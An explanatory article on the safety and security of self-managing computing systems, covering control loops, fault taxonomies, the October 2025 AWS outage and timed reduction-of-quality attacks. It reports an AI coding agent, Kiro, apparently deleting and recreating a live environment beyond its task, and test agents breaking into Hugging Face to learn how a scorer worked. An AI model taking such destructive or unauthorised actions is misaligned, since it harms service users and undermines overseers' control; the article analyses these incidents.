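# Safety and Security of Self-Managing, Self-Aware Computing Systems: Telling Malicious from Benign Behaviour

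## Self-managing and self-aware systems and their control loop

An autonomic, or self-managing, computing system configures, repairs, optimises and protects itself to meet goals that people set, such as loading pages within a second at no more than a certain cost. Its software does work that a system administrator would otherwise do by hand, such as starting and stopping machines, changing settings, installing and removing programs, and disconnecting a computer that an intruder may have taken over. Some of these systems also keep a model of their own state and behaviour, update it as they run, and use it to choose what to do next. Engineers call these systems self-aware, which does not imply that they are conscious.

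An online shop, for example, might have web servers that answer customers' browsers, a database of stock and orders, and a program that manages both. The program adds servers when the shop is busy, restores the previous version of the shop's software when a new one malfunctions, and isolates a machine whose behaviour looks dangerous. Usually nobody approves these steps. An outsider would see machines appear, software change and connections drop, sometimes all within a minute, and could not tell from that alone whether the shop was healthy, broken or under attack.

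### Why IBM wanted computers to run themselves

Paul Horn, then head of IBM's research division, introduced the term "autonomic computing" in a March 2001 speech to the National Academy of Engineering. A manifesto under his name, IBM's *autonomic computing*, followed in October. eWeek's *IBM Pushes Autonomic Computing* explained at the time that he took the word from the autonomic nervous system, which keeps a body breathing without conscious effort.

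Horn argued that complexity had become the industry's main obstacle. Some operating environments already ran to more than 30 million lines of code, written by over 4,000 programmers. He cited estimates that a world with a billion people and millions of businesses online would need more than 200 million IT workers, close to the population of the United States. His second argument, that people would be too slow even if there were enough of them, has aged better. A single server could offer hundreds of configuration choices, a company might own thousands of servers, and the choices often had to be made in minutes or seconds.

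IBM had a commercial interest in the idea, since it had begun building autonomic features into its own products that April. Some parts of the idea were not new. IBM itself pointed to internet routing, disk arrays that recover data after a drive fails, and mainframes with enough self-diagnosis to stay available 99.999 per cent of the time. Horn wanted similar capabilities across whole networks of machines from different makers. He also conceded the paradox that engineers would have to build more complex systems to make life simpler for administrators.

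The manifesto listed eight characteristics of an autonomic system, the first being that it must "know itself". The IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003) organised the programme around four aims in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, and these aims are still used.

Self-configuration means components install and connect themselves according to high-level policies, which are machine-readable statements of what the system must achieve and what it may do. A new web server in the shop registers itself, and the rest of the shop's system begins to send it customers' requests. Self-optimisation means the system keeps tuning itself; a large database may have hundreds of adjustable parameters, and few people know how to set them.

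Self-healing is the detection, diagnosis and repair of faults. Kephart and Chess illustrate it with an accounting system upgrade that installs five software modules. Minutes after installation, automatic tests find wrong output in three of them, and the system immediately reverts to the old version. A diagnostic component then combines the log files with a map of which modules depend on which, infers that one of the three is at fault, and sends a report to a human developer. The system restores service before it diagnoses the fault, which suits customers but means that it acts without knowing the cause.

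Self-protection, the fourth aim, means defending the whole system against large-scale problems that self-healing has not corrected, and using early warnings to prevent them. Kephart and Chess attribute these problems to "malicious attacks or cascading failures", and elsewhere they describe autonomic systems as coping with failures "both innocent and malicious". They thus group attacks with accidents. This is reasonable when both have the same remedy, but it leaves open how the system is to tell them apart when the remedies differ.

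### Manager and managed system

*Security in an autonomic computing environment* (Chess, Palmer and White, 2003) describes the basic building block, the autonomic element, as a functional unit and a management unit. The functional unit does the useful work, such as storing data or serving web pages. The management unit oversees it, obtains the resources it needs, reconfigures it when conditions change and negotiates with other elements. In the shop, the web servers and the database are the managed system, and the program that oversees them is the manager.

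The two units have separate channels to the outside world. Customers' orders travel over the functional channels, while access requests and service agreements travel over the management channels. No other element may supply anything to the functional unit, or obtain anything from it, without the management unit's permission. For example, a payment company's computer could not query the shop's database until the management unit agreed.

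*ActivFORMS* (Weyns and Iftikhar, 2019), a work on engineering self-adaptive systems, makes the same distinction by type of concern. The managed system deals with the shop's business, and the manager deals with adaptation. The distinction is useful for security because the two parts need different defences. An intruder who can alter the manager's policies can do everything the manager can, whereas an intruder on one web server controls only that server. Real systems do not always separate the two parts so clearly. Kephart and Chess expected that the distinction might eventually become merely conceptual, or disappear, as designers built management into the components themselves.

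### Once round the loop

The manager works in a cycle called MAPE-K, which has four steps (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) that share a store of knowledge. Suppose the shop has ten web servers, its owner wants them about 60 per cent busy on average, and a sale begins on Friday evening.

In the *monitor* stage, the manager collects telemetry, which is the logs, measurements and request traces that show the system's state. For the shop, this includes requests per second, the time each page takes, the share of requests that fail, the load on each processor and the connections each machine opens. In IBM's *Autonomic Computing* (2004), a set of slides on the architecture, this stage also organises the raw details into situations that call for analysis. For example, ten load readings of around 90 per cent become a single situation in which the web servers are overloaded.

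*Analyse.* Here the manager determines whether anything needs to change. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running software across many machines, scales applications with a simple rule. If $n$ copies of a program are running, $u$ is the measured load and $u^{*}$ the target, the number wanted is

$$n' = \lceil n \times u / u^{*} \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With ten servers at 90 per cent and a target of 60, the shop needs 10 × 90/60 = 15.

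In the *plan* step, the manager chooses an adaptive action, which is a change to the managed system or to itself. It might start five more servers or switch off the personalised recommendations, which use a lot of processor time. Policy narrows the choice. If the owner allows at most forty servers and wants recommendations left on during sales, the manager chooses to start the five servers.

In the *execute* step, the manager starts the machines, waits until each one answers a test request and then directs customers to them. If demand holds steady, the average load settles at 60 per cent.

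*Knowledge.* All four stages read and write a common store. According to Weyns and Iftikhar, it holds data about the managed system, its environment and the goals of adaptation, and other working data. Chess and colleagues list security-related items: which other elements an element depends on and how far it trusts each, whether its software has security updates waiting, and whom to notify when something suspicious happens.

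The store must also record the manager's own recent actions. Suppose the load requires five more servers, the manager checks it every fifteen seconds, and a new server takes two minutes to start. A manager that counted only running servers would order five more at every check, and would have ordered forty by the time the first five were running. Horn had raised this difficulty in his manifesto, asking how often a system should act, how much delay it can accept between an action and its effect, and how both affect its stability. *ActivFORMS* avoids this problem by assuming that the system's surroundings change much more slowly than the manager adapts. A sudden surge of customers can break that assumption, and so can an attacker who times requests to the loop.

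The same cycle produces the shop's other two actions. In the first, errors jump ten minutes after a software release, the analysis links the two events, and the manager restores the previous version. In the second, a web server that normally connects only to the database begins to contact an unfamiliar address, and the manager cuts the server's network connection. In each case the manager changes the system in response to a pattern in the telemetry, and none of the four stages requires it to establish who or what produced that pattern.

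### What self-awareness adds

An ordinary feedback loop compares a measurement with a target and reacts to the gap. The scaling rule above contains no description of the shop, so it would set the number of servers to fifteen even if the database could keep up with at most twelve. The extra three would only add to the queue.

A self-aware system has a model that could reveal this beforehand. The standard definitions come from a seminar that Samuel Kounev, Jeffrey Kephart and two colleagues organised at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. The seminar's report, *Model-driven Algorithms and Architectures for Self-Aware Computing Systems* (2015), requires a self-aware system to have three properties, though each can be present in varying degrees. The system must be self-reflective, with up-to-date information about its own software, hardware and goals. It must be self-predictive, able to forecast the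 effects of outside changes and of its own possible actions. It must also be self-adaptive, changing itself ahead of need so that it keeps meeting its goals. A working group at the seminar then produced a broader definition, in which self-aware systems continually learn models of themselves and their environment and reason with those models to act in accordance with higher-level goals, which may themselves change.

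The difference is clearest at the loop's planning stage. The manager drafts a plan, uses the model to predict its effects, and repeats both steps until it finds a plan that should work. The shop's manager would test fifteen servers in the model, find that the database becomes the bottleneck, and add a second copy of the database instead.

*Architectural Aspects of Self-Aware and Self-Expressive Computing Systems* (Lewis, Chandra and colleagues, 2015) gives a different account, with numbered levels. It adapts five kinds of human self-knowledge that the psychologist Ulric Neisser distinguished.

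| Level | What the system can learn | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus awareness | What is acting on it now | The web servers are 90 per cent busy |
| Interaction awareness | That its own actions provoke reactions elsewhere | Extra web servers slow the database down |
| Time awareness | What has happened before and what is likely to come | Friday evenings bring twice the usual trade |
| Goal awareness | Its current goals and constraints, in a form it can reason about | During a sale, speed matters more than cost |
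| Meta-self-awareness | Which of these levels it uses, and how | The forecasting method has been wrong all week, so another should replace it |

Each level except the last can concern what happens inside the system (private self-awareness) or its surroundings and its effect on them (public self-awareness). Stimulus awareness is a precondition for the other levels, but a designer need not include them all. Chen, Faniyi and colleagues (2014), in *The Handbook of Engineering Self-Aware and Self-Expressive Systems*, advise including only the levels that bring an identifiable benefit, since each uses computation and adds complexity.

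The two accounts differ on the simplest cases. For Chen and colleagues, a server farm that runs on if-then rules has the lowest level of self-awareness, but under the Dagstuhl definition it has none because it predicts nothing. Lewis and colleagues themselves hold that a system that cannot update its knowledge merely reflects its programmer's expertise, which is hard to reconcile with counting a static rule as any kind of awareness. The stricter definition is more useful for security. A model that the system updates as it runs lets it anticipate trouble, but also gives an attacker something new to mislead.

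Lewis reports in *Self-aware Computing Systems* that several separate research communities had arrived at roughly the same hypothesis, that self-aware systems manage trade-offs between goals better in complex and changing conditions. Lewis and colleagues offer limited evidence for this. They compared their own design for choosing among cloud services with an older three-layer architecture and judged that theirs coped better with changing goals and workloads, though it might need more communication. The comparison was a qualitative review of scenarios, which the designers carried out themselves. Lewis also mentions that a system with a model of itself may be able to explain to people why it acted. This ability matters a good deal for telling good behaviour from bad.

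### Where such systems run

Cloud autoscaling, which automatically adds and removes servers, is the most ordinary case, and Weyns and Iftikhar call it a classic example of self-adaptation. Designers are still adjusting its control loop. Kubernetes 1.33, released in April 2025, added an experimental setting for how far the load may stray from its target before the autoscaler reacts. Until then, this margin had been the same for every application on a cluster.

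Telephone networks are also moving toward self-management. In early 2025, Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud announced RAN Guardian, an AI agent that monitors the operator's mobile radio network for anomalies and works out corrections.

In company data centres, the practice is called AIOps, short for AI in IT operations. Older AIOps tools use machine learning to group related alerts, detect unusual measurements and suggest a likely cause. Newer ones are language-model agents, which read logs, query monitoring tools and propose or run commands. In May 2025, Microsoft presented Azure SRE Agent, which investigates alerts and carries out repairs with a person's approval. In December 2025, Amazon released a preview of AWS DevOps Agent, which traces the cause of an incident and drafts a plan to contain it.

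Kephart and Chess predicted that automated functions would first gather information for administrators, then advise them, and finally make lower-level decisions on their own. Autoscalers reached the last stage long ago. The repair agents of 2025 began closer to the advisory stage, but have a wider range of possible actions. *ActivFORMS* assumes a limited, if large, number of configurations that the manager can compare, whereas a language model with access to a command line can compose an action that no engineer listed.

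According to Dagstuhl, Kephart's 2011 review of the field found a great deal of work on self-optimisation but considerably less on the other three aims, self-protection, self-healing and self-configuration. The reason was apparently a lack of benchmarks. Response time is easy to measure and compare, but there was no similar measure of how well a system protects itself.

### Nobody at the console

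Administrators who made every change by hand also provided unplanned security, because they noticed when something looked wrong. Chess and colleagues saw in 2003 that autonomic computing would remove this safeguard, because a system that still depended on people to spot odd behaviour would save them little work. An autonomic system would therefore have to respond correctly by itself to everything from "benign but unusual events to outright attacks", and they accepted that its detection would always be approximate, with false alarms, missed intrusions or both.

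They had one encouraging precedent, an "immune system" against computer viruses that IBM built in the 1990s. It sent suspicious files to an analysis centre, let them spread there in a protected environment, and extracted a pattern for recognising them. Chess and colleagues report that these patterns detected viruses better than those experts chose by hand, and raised fewer false alarms, although experts had doubted that a program could match a skilled analyst. The system passed difficult cases to people. But it could take a file away and experiment on it without risk to anyone, whereas the shop's manager has to judge live behaviour, much of which it has caused itself, while customers wait.

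Suppose the shop's traffic triples at nine on Friday evening. Half the requests come from addresses it has never served, and one of the new servers has opened a connection to a machine abroad. The manager has seconds to decide whether to add capacity, roll back the afternoon's software release, isolate the server or do nothing. An employee might remember that marketing had just sent out a voucher and that the new release uses a foreign payment company. The manager has those facts only if somebody has put them into its telemetry, policies or model.

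## Malicious, faulty and merely unexpected adaptation

An administrator who finds that the shop's manager did something odd overnight can ask whether the action was expected, whether it was authorised, whether it was warranted and whether it did harm. An action is expected if it fits the baseline, the description of the system's normal behaviour. It is authorised if the policy and the manager's access rights allow it, and warranted if the true state of the system justifies it.

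The four answers vary independently. The table starts with an ordinary Friday sale, in which the manager adds five servers because customers need them. Each later row changes only one of the four answers.

| What the manager does | Expected | Authorised | Warranted | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds five servers for the Friday sale | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adds twenty on a Tuesday morning, after a celebrity recommends the shop | No | Yes | Yes | No |
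| Starts a forty-first server during the sale; last year's sale needed forty-five, but the owner has since set the limit at forty | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Adds five servers on a Friday because a load meter is stuck at 90 per cent; they stand idle for an hour | Yes | Yes | No | No, apart from a tiny bill |
| Rolls back a faulty release, as it often does, and loses ten minutes of orders that the old version cannot read | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

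The manager can answer the first two questions immediately by comparing the action with its baseline and its policy. Whether the action is warranted is harder to determine, because the manager observes the system only through telemetry, which a stuck meter can corrupt. It can therefore apply its rules correctly and still take an unwarranted action. Harm may take days to appear, and its size depends on what would have happened otherwise, since losing ten minutes of orders may be better than leaving the faulty release in place for another hour.

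Deciding whether an action is malicious requires a fifth question, whether somebody caused it in order to do harm. Suppose the manager disconnects a healthy web server after a burst of alerts, and customers lose their baskets. This is a fault if a broken sensor produced the alerts and an attack if a competitor forged them, but the first four answers are the same in both cases. An action can also be malicious when all four answers are reassuring. For example, an engineer who plans to steal the customer database next week might have the manager copy it tonight, when a scheduled backup is due and he is authorised to request one.

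### Sorting faults by objective and intent

Engineers take much of their vocabulary for such cases from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). The paper defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. Under this definition, somebody has to decide what the cause was, and attacks count as faults. The narrower usage of "fault" excludes causes introduced in order to do harm.

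Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints. Five apply to any fault: whether it arises in development or use, lies inside or outside the system, comes from people or nature, affects hardware or software, and is permanent or temporary. The other three (objective, intent and capability) apply only to faults that people cause. Each viewpoint has two options, which would give 256 classes, and they identified 31 of these as likely.

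Malicious faults differ from all others in their objective. People introduce them to stop a service, access confidential information or alter the system improperly. They may do so with hidden code, such as a virus or a program that waits for a date and then deletes files, or by trying to break into the system.

Intent divides only the nonmalicious faults. Some are mistakes, in which a person does something without being aware of it, such as typing 400 instead of 40 as the limit on servers. Others are deliberate. An engineer might switch off the tests on new servers during a sale because the tests slow the launch, and realise this was a bad decision only when broken servers start taking customer orders. A deliberate fault in this scheme therefore need not involve any wish to harm, and proof in a log that an engineer acted on purpose is weak evidence of an attack.

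The criterion of capability separates accidents from incompetence. Avižienis and colleagues expect that a board of inquiry or a court may be needed to decide which of the two caused a serious loss.

The scheme is hard to apply to self-managing systems. A *reconfiguration fault* is a wrong setting that somebody introduces while changing a running system. An autonomic manager changes settings all day, so it has far more opportunities to introduce one than an administrator who makes a few changes a week. But the scheme attributes objectives and intent to people, so to classify a bad setting that the manager chose, an investigator has to trace it to whoever wrote the manager's code, set its policy or gave it false data.

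One incident can also involve both an attack and an innocent fault. An intruder usually needs a vulnerability, which is typically a programmer's mistake. If someone exploits such a mistake to make the shop's manager delete a database, the owner needs to keep the intruder out and also fix the bug.

### A buyer that obeys its policy

A manager can do damage without a bug in its code or an intruder. *Autonomic Computing: Freedom or Threat?* (Fink and Frincke, 2007) describes a hypothetical manager that negotiates with an internet provider over bandwidth for a company's online store. Its policy is to spend as little as possible while covering the peak demand predicted from the past seven days' trend, so it buys less bandwidth when trade is slow. The policy doesn't account for holidays or for a product that suddenly becomes popular. If demand peaks at 1,000 requests a second in a quiet week and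 3,000 in the holiday rush, a connection sized for the quiet week can carry only a third of the holiday peak.

This manager routinely cuts bandwidth after a slow week, and its policy allows the cut. The cut is still unwarranted because the holiday is coming, even if the manager has no data about it, and the store loses sales. Nobody intended any harm. Avižienis and colleagues would call this a specification fault, since the service does what its description requires and the description is wrong. They note that people may recognise such a failure only by its consequences, and may disagree about whether it was a failure. Comparing the manager with its baseline would not have exposed the problem, because it was behaving as it always had.

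### How Amazon's automation emptied a directory entry

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a large part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, stopped working properly. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the trouble to software that maintains DNS records for DynamoDB, a database service on which many other Amazon services depend. To reach DynamoDB, a program looks up its name in DNS, the internet's directory, and receives the numerical addresses of machines that can answer. AWS relies on automation to keep hundreds of thousands of these records current.

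The automation has two parts. The Planner monitors the health and capacity of the load balancers, the machines that share out incoming requests, and regularly writes a new plan that sets which load balancers each domain name points to. The Enactor applies the plans. In control-loop terms, the Planner monitors, analyses and plans, and the Enactor executes. Three copies of the Enactor run independently in separate groups of data centres, so that plans can still be applied if one is lost. Before a copy begins to apply a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the one already in place.

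1. One Enactor picked up a plan, and the check passed. It then met unusually long delays and had to retry its update on several names.
2. The Planner meanwhile went on producing newer plans.
3. A second Enactor took one of the newer plans and quickly applied it to every name.
4. Having finished, the second Enactor started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
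5. At the same time, the delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main name for the region and wrote its old plan over the new one. Its check was out of date by then, and it did not check again.
6. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was many generations behind. Because that plan was now the one in use, all the addresses disappeared with it and the directory entry was empty.
7. The deletion left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply any further plan. The automation could not repair the record, and people had to.

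New connections to DynamoDB in the region began to fail at 11:48 pm Pacific time. Engineers identified the DNS records as the source fifty minutes later and had restored them all by 2:25 am, but problems in other services lasted into the afternoon.

Applying a plan and deleting an old one are both routine actions that the Enactors had full authority to take, but neither was warranted when it happened. In the taxonomy, this was a nonmalicious development fault that lay dormant until an unlucky sequence of delays activated it. An intruder who wanted to cut off DynamoDB could have emptied the same record, and customers would have seen the same failure.

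A second episode that morning shows even more plainly that a system can have the authority to act without warrant. As the region recovered, the system that checks the health of AWS's network load balancers brought new servers into service before their network settings had reached them, so some checks failed although the machines were healthy. The automation removed these machines from the directory, restored them when the next check succeeded, and then removed them again. The extra work slowed the checking system, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that took more working capacity out of service. AWS engineers ended this at 9:36 by switching off the automatic failover.

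### A disputed case: Amazon's Kiro agent

In early 2026, the Financial Times reported on another AWS disruption, from December 2025. According to the report, as relayed by The Standard, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes to a customer-facing system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed.

Amazon confirmed the disruption but said it was brief and affected only one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions. The company blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, the setting that determines what a user or program may do. It argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Amazon also called the newspaper's report of a second such outage entirely false. In its statement, it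 neither confirmed nor denied the deletion.

The argument continued in March, when Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents had originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference was removed before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon replied that only one of them had involved AI, and that that incident's cause was unrelated to AI.

The two accounts of the December disruption are largely about different questions. Amazon's explanation is about authority, because a correctly configured role would have prevented the change. The newspaper's account is about warrant, because deleting a whole environment was apparently much more than the task required. Both may be right, and neither involves malice. Amazon's version also shows that "authorised" is ambiguous. The role permitted the change, although its owners had not meant it to, so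 a program that only compared the action with the recorded permissions would have allowed it.

Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon had blamed the October outage on a bug in its automation software. It blamed the December outage on a user. An investigator could trace either outage further back. For instance, Engadget reports that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of having 80 per cent of employees use Kiro every week. Investigators partly choose which link in such a chain to call "the" cause, as the phrase "adjudged or hypothesized" allows.

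### Does the purpose matter?

Chess and colleagues explain why it can be a mistake to consider only effects and ignore purpose, though doing so might seem reasonable when none of these cases involved an attacker. People who design for reliability usually assume that errors are independent, so that two at once are much rarer than one. An attacker can cause several at once because that serves the attack, and also has a reason to hide them.

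Suppose the shop spreads a file over nine storage servers so that any five can rebuild it. If each server is down one day in a hundred, independently of the others, five or more will be down together, making the file unavailable, about once in 80 million days. But an intruder who finds one flaw that all nine share might disable them in an afternoon.

Fink and Frincke consider it certain that attackers will adapt to autonomic systems and use them for their own ends. Unlike a failing disk, an attacker can observe how the manager responds and plan the next attempt around that response. Restarting a crashed web server may solve the problem if a memory leak caused the crash, but if an intruder caused it, the restart may wipe the evidence and leave the way in open.

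METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has made a similar argument about AI agents. The Decoder reported in 2026 that METR wants companies to investigate which "motives" drove their agents' most serious misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced those motives. Closing one loophole achieves little if the same motive leads the agent to exploit another.

The opposing view starts from what an engineer can control. *SAFE and Secure* presents a method of hazard analysis that describes the immediate effects of an error separately from its cause, and uses the same set of effects for faults and attacks. A wrong stock figure, for example, is described in the same way whether a fault or an attacker produced it. STPA-Sec, the security version of the safety method System-Theoretic Process Analysis, likewise works from the losses that an owner wants to prevent. For the shop's owner, one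 such loss is the only copy of the order database. A rule that no single command may delete the last copy protects against a careless engineer, a badly timed clean-up and an intruder, without anyone having to establish a motive first.

Some of AWS's repairs after October are of this kind. The company is adding a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover. Engineers decided on the limit after false readings, but it should also reduce the effect of forged ones. Chess and colleagues emphasise what makes attacks special, but they also recommend a defence that works against both attacks and faults, which is to keep the system's data in encrypted, redundant copies. They cite techniques that can restore the data even when a third to a half of the copies are corrupt.

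An analysis that starts from losses can miss attacks that don't disrupt the service. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* criticises the method for overlooking problems that matter for security but not for safety, such as breaches of confidentiality. For example, a thief could copy the shop's customer list while every page still loads on time. The owner can catch many of these attacks by counting disclosure as a loss, so this objection is weaker than the one about independence.

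That objection still holds, because how many copies are enough depends on whether someone might attack them together. But a designer can answer it by assuming that attackers exist, without identifying one. The effect-based view is therefore right about the first response to most incidents, and about what the system must never be able to do. The purpose behind a particular incident matters mainly for what the owner does after that first response. The owner has to repair the cause of a fault, but after an attack also has to change passwords, search for whatever else the intruder touched and expect another attempt.

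### Whose purpose?

An outside attacker has no authority over the shop, so breaking in already violates a rule. An insider's purpose is harder to detect. Avižienis and colleagues count corrupt insiders among intruders, and treat operators who exceed their rights as attempting an intrusion. They also recognise that an authorised administrator, like the engineer with his well-timed backup, may have malicious objectives. Only the reason for that backup is wrong, so checks on the first four questions would not catch him.

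Sometimes it also makes sense to ask about the system's own purpose. A manager that predicts the effects of several plans and picks the one that best serves its goals is choosing an action for the sake of an outcome, whether or not it experiences doing so. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention in a way that could apply to such a machine. They assume an agent that acts to maximise its expected utility. The agent must have a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. It must also have probabilities, from before it acts, for the different ways the world might be, and a utility, which is a number for how good each outcome would be.

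An agent intended an *action* if it took the action, could have done something else, and expected no alternative to turn out better. Whether it intended an *outcome* requires a further test. Imagine that the outcome were going to happen anyway. If some other action would then have served the agent at least as well, the outcome was what it was after. In symbols, the test for a set of outcomes $O$ and an action $a$ is

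$$EU(a) \le \max_{a' \in REF(a)} EU(a';\, O \leftarrow O_a)$$

Here $EU$ is expected utility, $REF(a)$ is a chosen set of alternatives to $a$, and $O \leftarrow O_a$ means that the outcomes in $O$ are held at the values $a$ would have given them. An agent may have several aims, and it loses its reason to act only when all of them are fixed. The definition therefore uses a smallest set that passes the test, and the agent intends to affect everything in that set. The agent intends the best of the results it thought possible. For example, a surgeon whose patient dies on the table intended to affect whether the patient lived, and intended the patient to survive.

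Suppose the shop's manager isolates a web server that is leaking data. The manager assigns a value of 10 to stopping the leak, −3 to losing customers' baskets and −1 to the isolation itself, so isolating the server is worth 6 and doing nothing is worth 0. If the leak were going to stop anyway, doing nothing would be worth 10 and the manager would leave the server alone, so it intends to stop the leak. If the baskets were going to be lost anyway, doing nothing would be worth −3 and the manager would still isolate the server, so losing the baskets is a side effect.

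If the utilities are changed so that lost baskets are worth 10 and the leak does not matter, isolating the server is worth 9. Doing nothing would be worth 10 if the baskets were going to be lost anyway, so the manager now intends customers to lose their baskets. An observer would see the same server go offline with the same consequences.

To apply this test to a real machine, an investigator would need a record of the machine's options, the causal model and probabilities it used, and its goals and their weights at the time. A log of actions and measurements contains none of these. A self-aware manager that drafts plans and predicts their effects already computes much of this information and could save it. The Kubernetes scaling rule has nothing comparable to save, because it calculates a number of servers from a load reading without comparing alternatives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not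 count an action as intended when it was the only one possible. Any purpose behind the scaling belongs to the person who set the target.

Even with complete records, the investigator would have to make some choices, including which alternatives to compare an action with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man with two job offers at the same pay. One job would impress his girlfriend and the other would please his parents, and he takes the first. Compared with having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, but compared with taking the other job, he intends only to impress her.

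The choice of variables matters too. If the shop's records use a single entry, "server offline", for both the end of the leak and the loss of the baskets, the test cannot separate the aim from the side effect. The two researchers accept that intention depends on the model and that people may disagree about which model is right. They also suspect that the calculation is intractable in general, although it becomes manageable when only a few outcomes matter to the agent.

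People can deserve blame for harm they did not intend, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame separately from intention. They ask how much more likely the action made the bad outcome than an alternative would have, and reduce the result if the alternative was burdensome. Suppose the store had a 60 per cent chance of being overwhelmed in December under the bandwidth policy, and a clause about holidays would have cut that to 10 per cent. The difference is 0.5, and since adding the clause would have taken very little effort, the policy writer's degree of blame is only slightly below 0.5. The probabilities need not be the ones the writer believed. A doctor who never read the warnings about a drug is judged by what he would have learned from them, and the same standard would suit an engineer who never looked at last year's sales.

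Language-model agents are the hardest case for the formal test, because nobody has written down their utilities. Investigators have to infer their goals from their written reasoning and actions. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of METR and Redwood Research, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how an automated scorer worked, rather than stealing answer keys.

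## Attacks timed to the system's own reactions

Amazon's outage in October 2025 depended on a bug, and the online store's bandwidth shortage on a badly written policy. An outsider can also make a manager damage its own service when the manager's code, policy and telemetry are all in order, by sending real requests at the moments when the manager's response to them will do the most harm.

An ordinary flood attack relies on volume. *Exploiting the Transients of Adaptation for RoQ Attacks on Internet Resources* (Guirguis, Bestavros and Matta, 2004) puts the number of hijacked computers behind MyDoom, which crashed the SCO Group's website in February 2004, at 100,000 to 200,000. Few attackers control so many machines, and an attack of that size is obvious. The paper describes a method that needs less traffic because it exploits the way adaptive systems settle after a disturbance. A computer sending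 data over the internet typically halves its rate when the network loses some of the data, then speeds up again gradually. A short burst of traffic that causes losses can therefore leave a link underused long after the burst ends, and the attacker can send another burst as soon as the link recovers.

They called this a reduction-of-quality attack, or RoQ (pronounced "rock"). It targets a system as it moves from one steady state to another, and can succeed with an average load far below the system's capacity.

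### Damage per request

Guirguis, Bestavros and colleagues (2005) applied the idea to web servers in *Reduction of Quality (RoQ) Attacks on Internet End-Systems*. Many servers have an admission controller, which turns some requests away so that the rest get a prompt answer. In the shop, it might show one customer in ten a message to try again later.

The attacker waits until the controller is admitting nearly every customer and then sends a burst of requests. The server overloads and starts to thrash, spending much of its time moving data between memory and disk instead of answering requests. The controller then turns customers away, and continues to do so well after the burst ends. Once it is admitting nearly every customer again, the attacker sends the next burst.

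Guirguis and colleagues measure such an attack by its potency:

$$\Pi = \frac{\text{damage}}{\text{cost}^{1/\Omega}}$$

Damage can be the number of legitimate requests the server turns away because of the attack, and cost can be the number of requests the attacker sends. The exponent describes how aggressive the attacker is. As $\Omega$ grows, cost matters less, and an attacker with an infinite $\Omega$ would flood the server. Guirguis and colleagues set $\Omega$ to 1, so potency is damage divided by cost, and a potency of 8 means the server turns away eight legitimate requests for each attack request.

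### One burst, worked through

Their controller follows a simple rule. If $a(i)$ is the share of requests it admits at step $i$, $u(i)$ the measured utilisation of the server and $u^{*}$ the target, then

$$a(i) = K\,(u^{*} - u(i)) + a(i-1)$$

The constant $K$ sets how strongly the controller reacts. In the paper's example, 100 legitimate requests arrive per time unit, the target utilisation is 0.7 and $K$ is 0.01. The server is 70 per cent utilised when it has 87.5 requests pending, so the controller settles at admitting 87.5 per cent of requests. That is close to the server's maximum of 90 completed requests per time unit. With 100 requests pending, the server is fully utilised and thrashes, which cuts its speed to 70 requests per time unit.

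Guirguis and colleagues do not give the size of their burst, so suppose it is 20 requests. The controller admits 17 or 18 of them, which raises the number of pending requests above 100 and utilisation to 1. The controller then lowers the admitted share by 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003 per time unit. Utilisation cannot exceed 1, so the cut stays this small however long the queue becomes. The queue keeps growing because about 87 requests enter per time unit and only 70 leave. It begins to shrink after almost 60 units, when the admitted share drops below 70 per cent, and the server then has to clear the backlog.

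The overload ends after $\theta$ units, when the server has finished everything the controller let in:

$$\theta\mu = \delta\,a(0) + \lambda \sum_{i=0}^{\theta} a(i)$$

Here $\mu$ is the thrashing server's speed (70), $\delta$ the size of the burst (20) and $\lambda$ the legitimate traffic (100). Since $a(i)$ falls by 0.003 per unit from 0.875, this is a quadratic equation, and its solution is about 121 units. In the first unit the controller turns away 0.3 more legitimate requests than before the attack, in the second 0.6, and so on. The total is

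$$\lambda K (1-u^{*})\,\frac{\theta(\theta+1)}{2} \approx 2{,}200$$

or about 110 for each attack request. By then the controller is admitting only half of all requests and the server is about one-third utilised. The controller raises the share again by less than 0.004 per unit, so it goes on refusing customers whom the server could easily handle.

Guirguis and colleagues did a numerical run with a burst every 50 units. The admitted share fell below 0.6, and each attack request shut out more than 100 legitimate ones. The calculation above gives similar damage, but the overload alone lasts longer than the 50 units between bursts. The published constants are therefore not quite consistent with the published timing, and the potency of 100 is best treated as a rough magnitude.

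A burst of 40 requests would prolong the overload by only one unit and halve the potency. Almost all the damage comes from pushing the server into thrashing, so an attacker does best with the smallest burst that does this.

One defence is to raise $K$ so that the controller reacts faster. This shortens the overload, and the attack's potency fell as $K$ rose in both the model and the laboratory. But a larger $K$ also makes the controller respond sharply to small fluctuations in ordinary traffic, which makes the service less stable when nobody is attacking it.

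### In the laboratory

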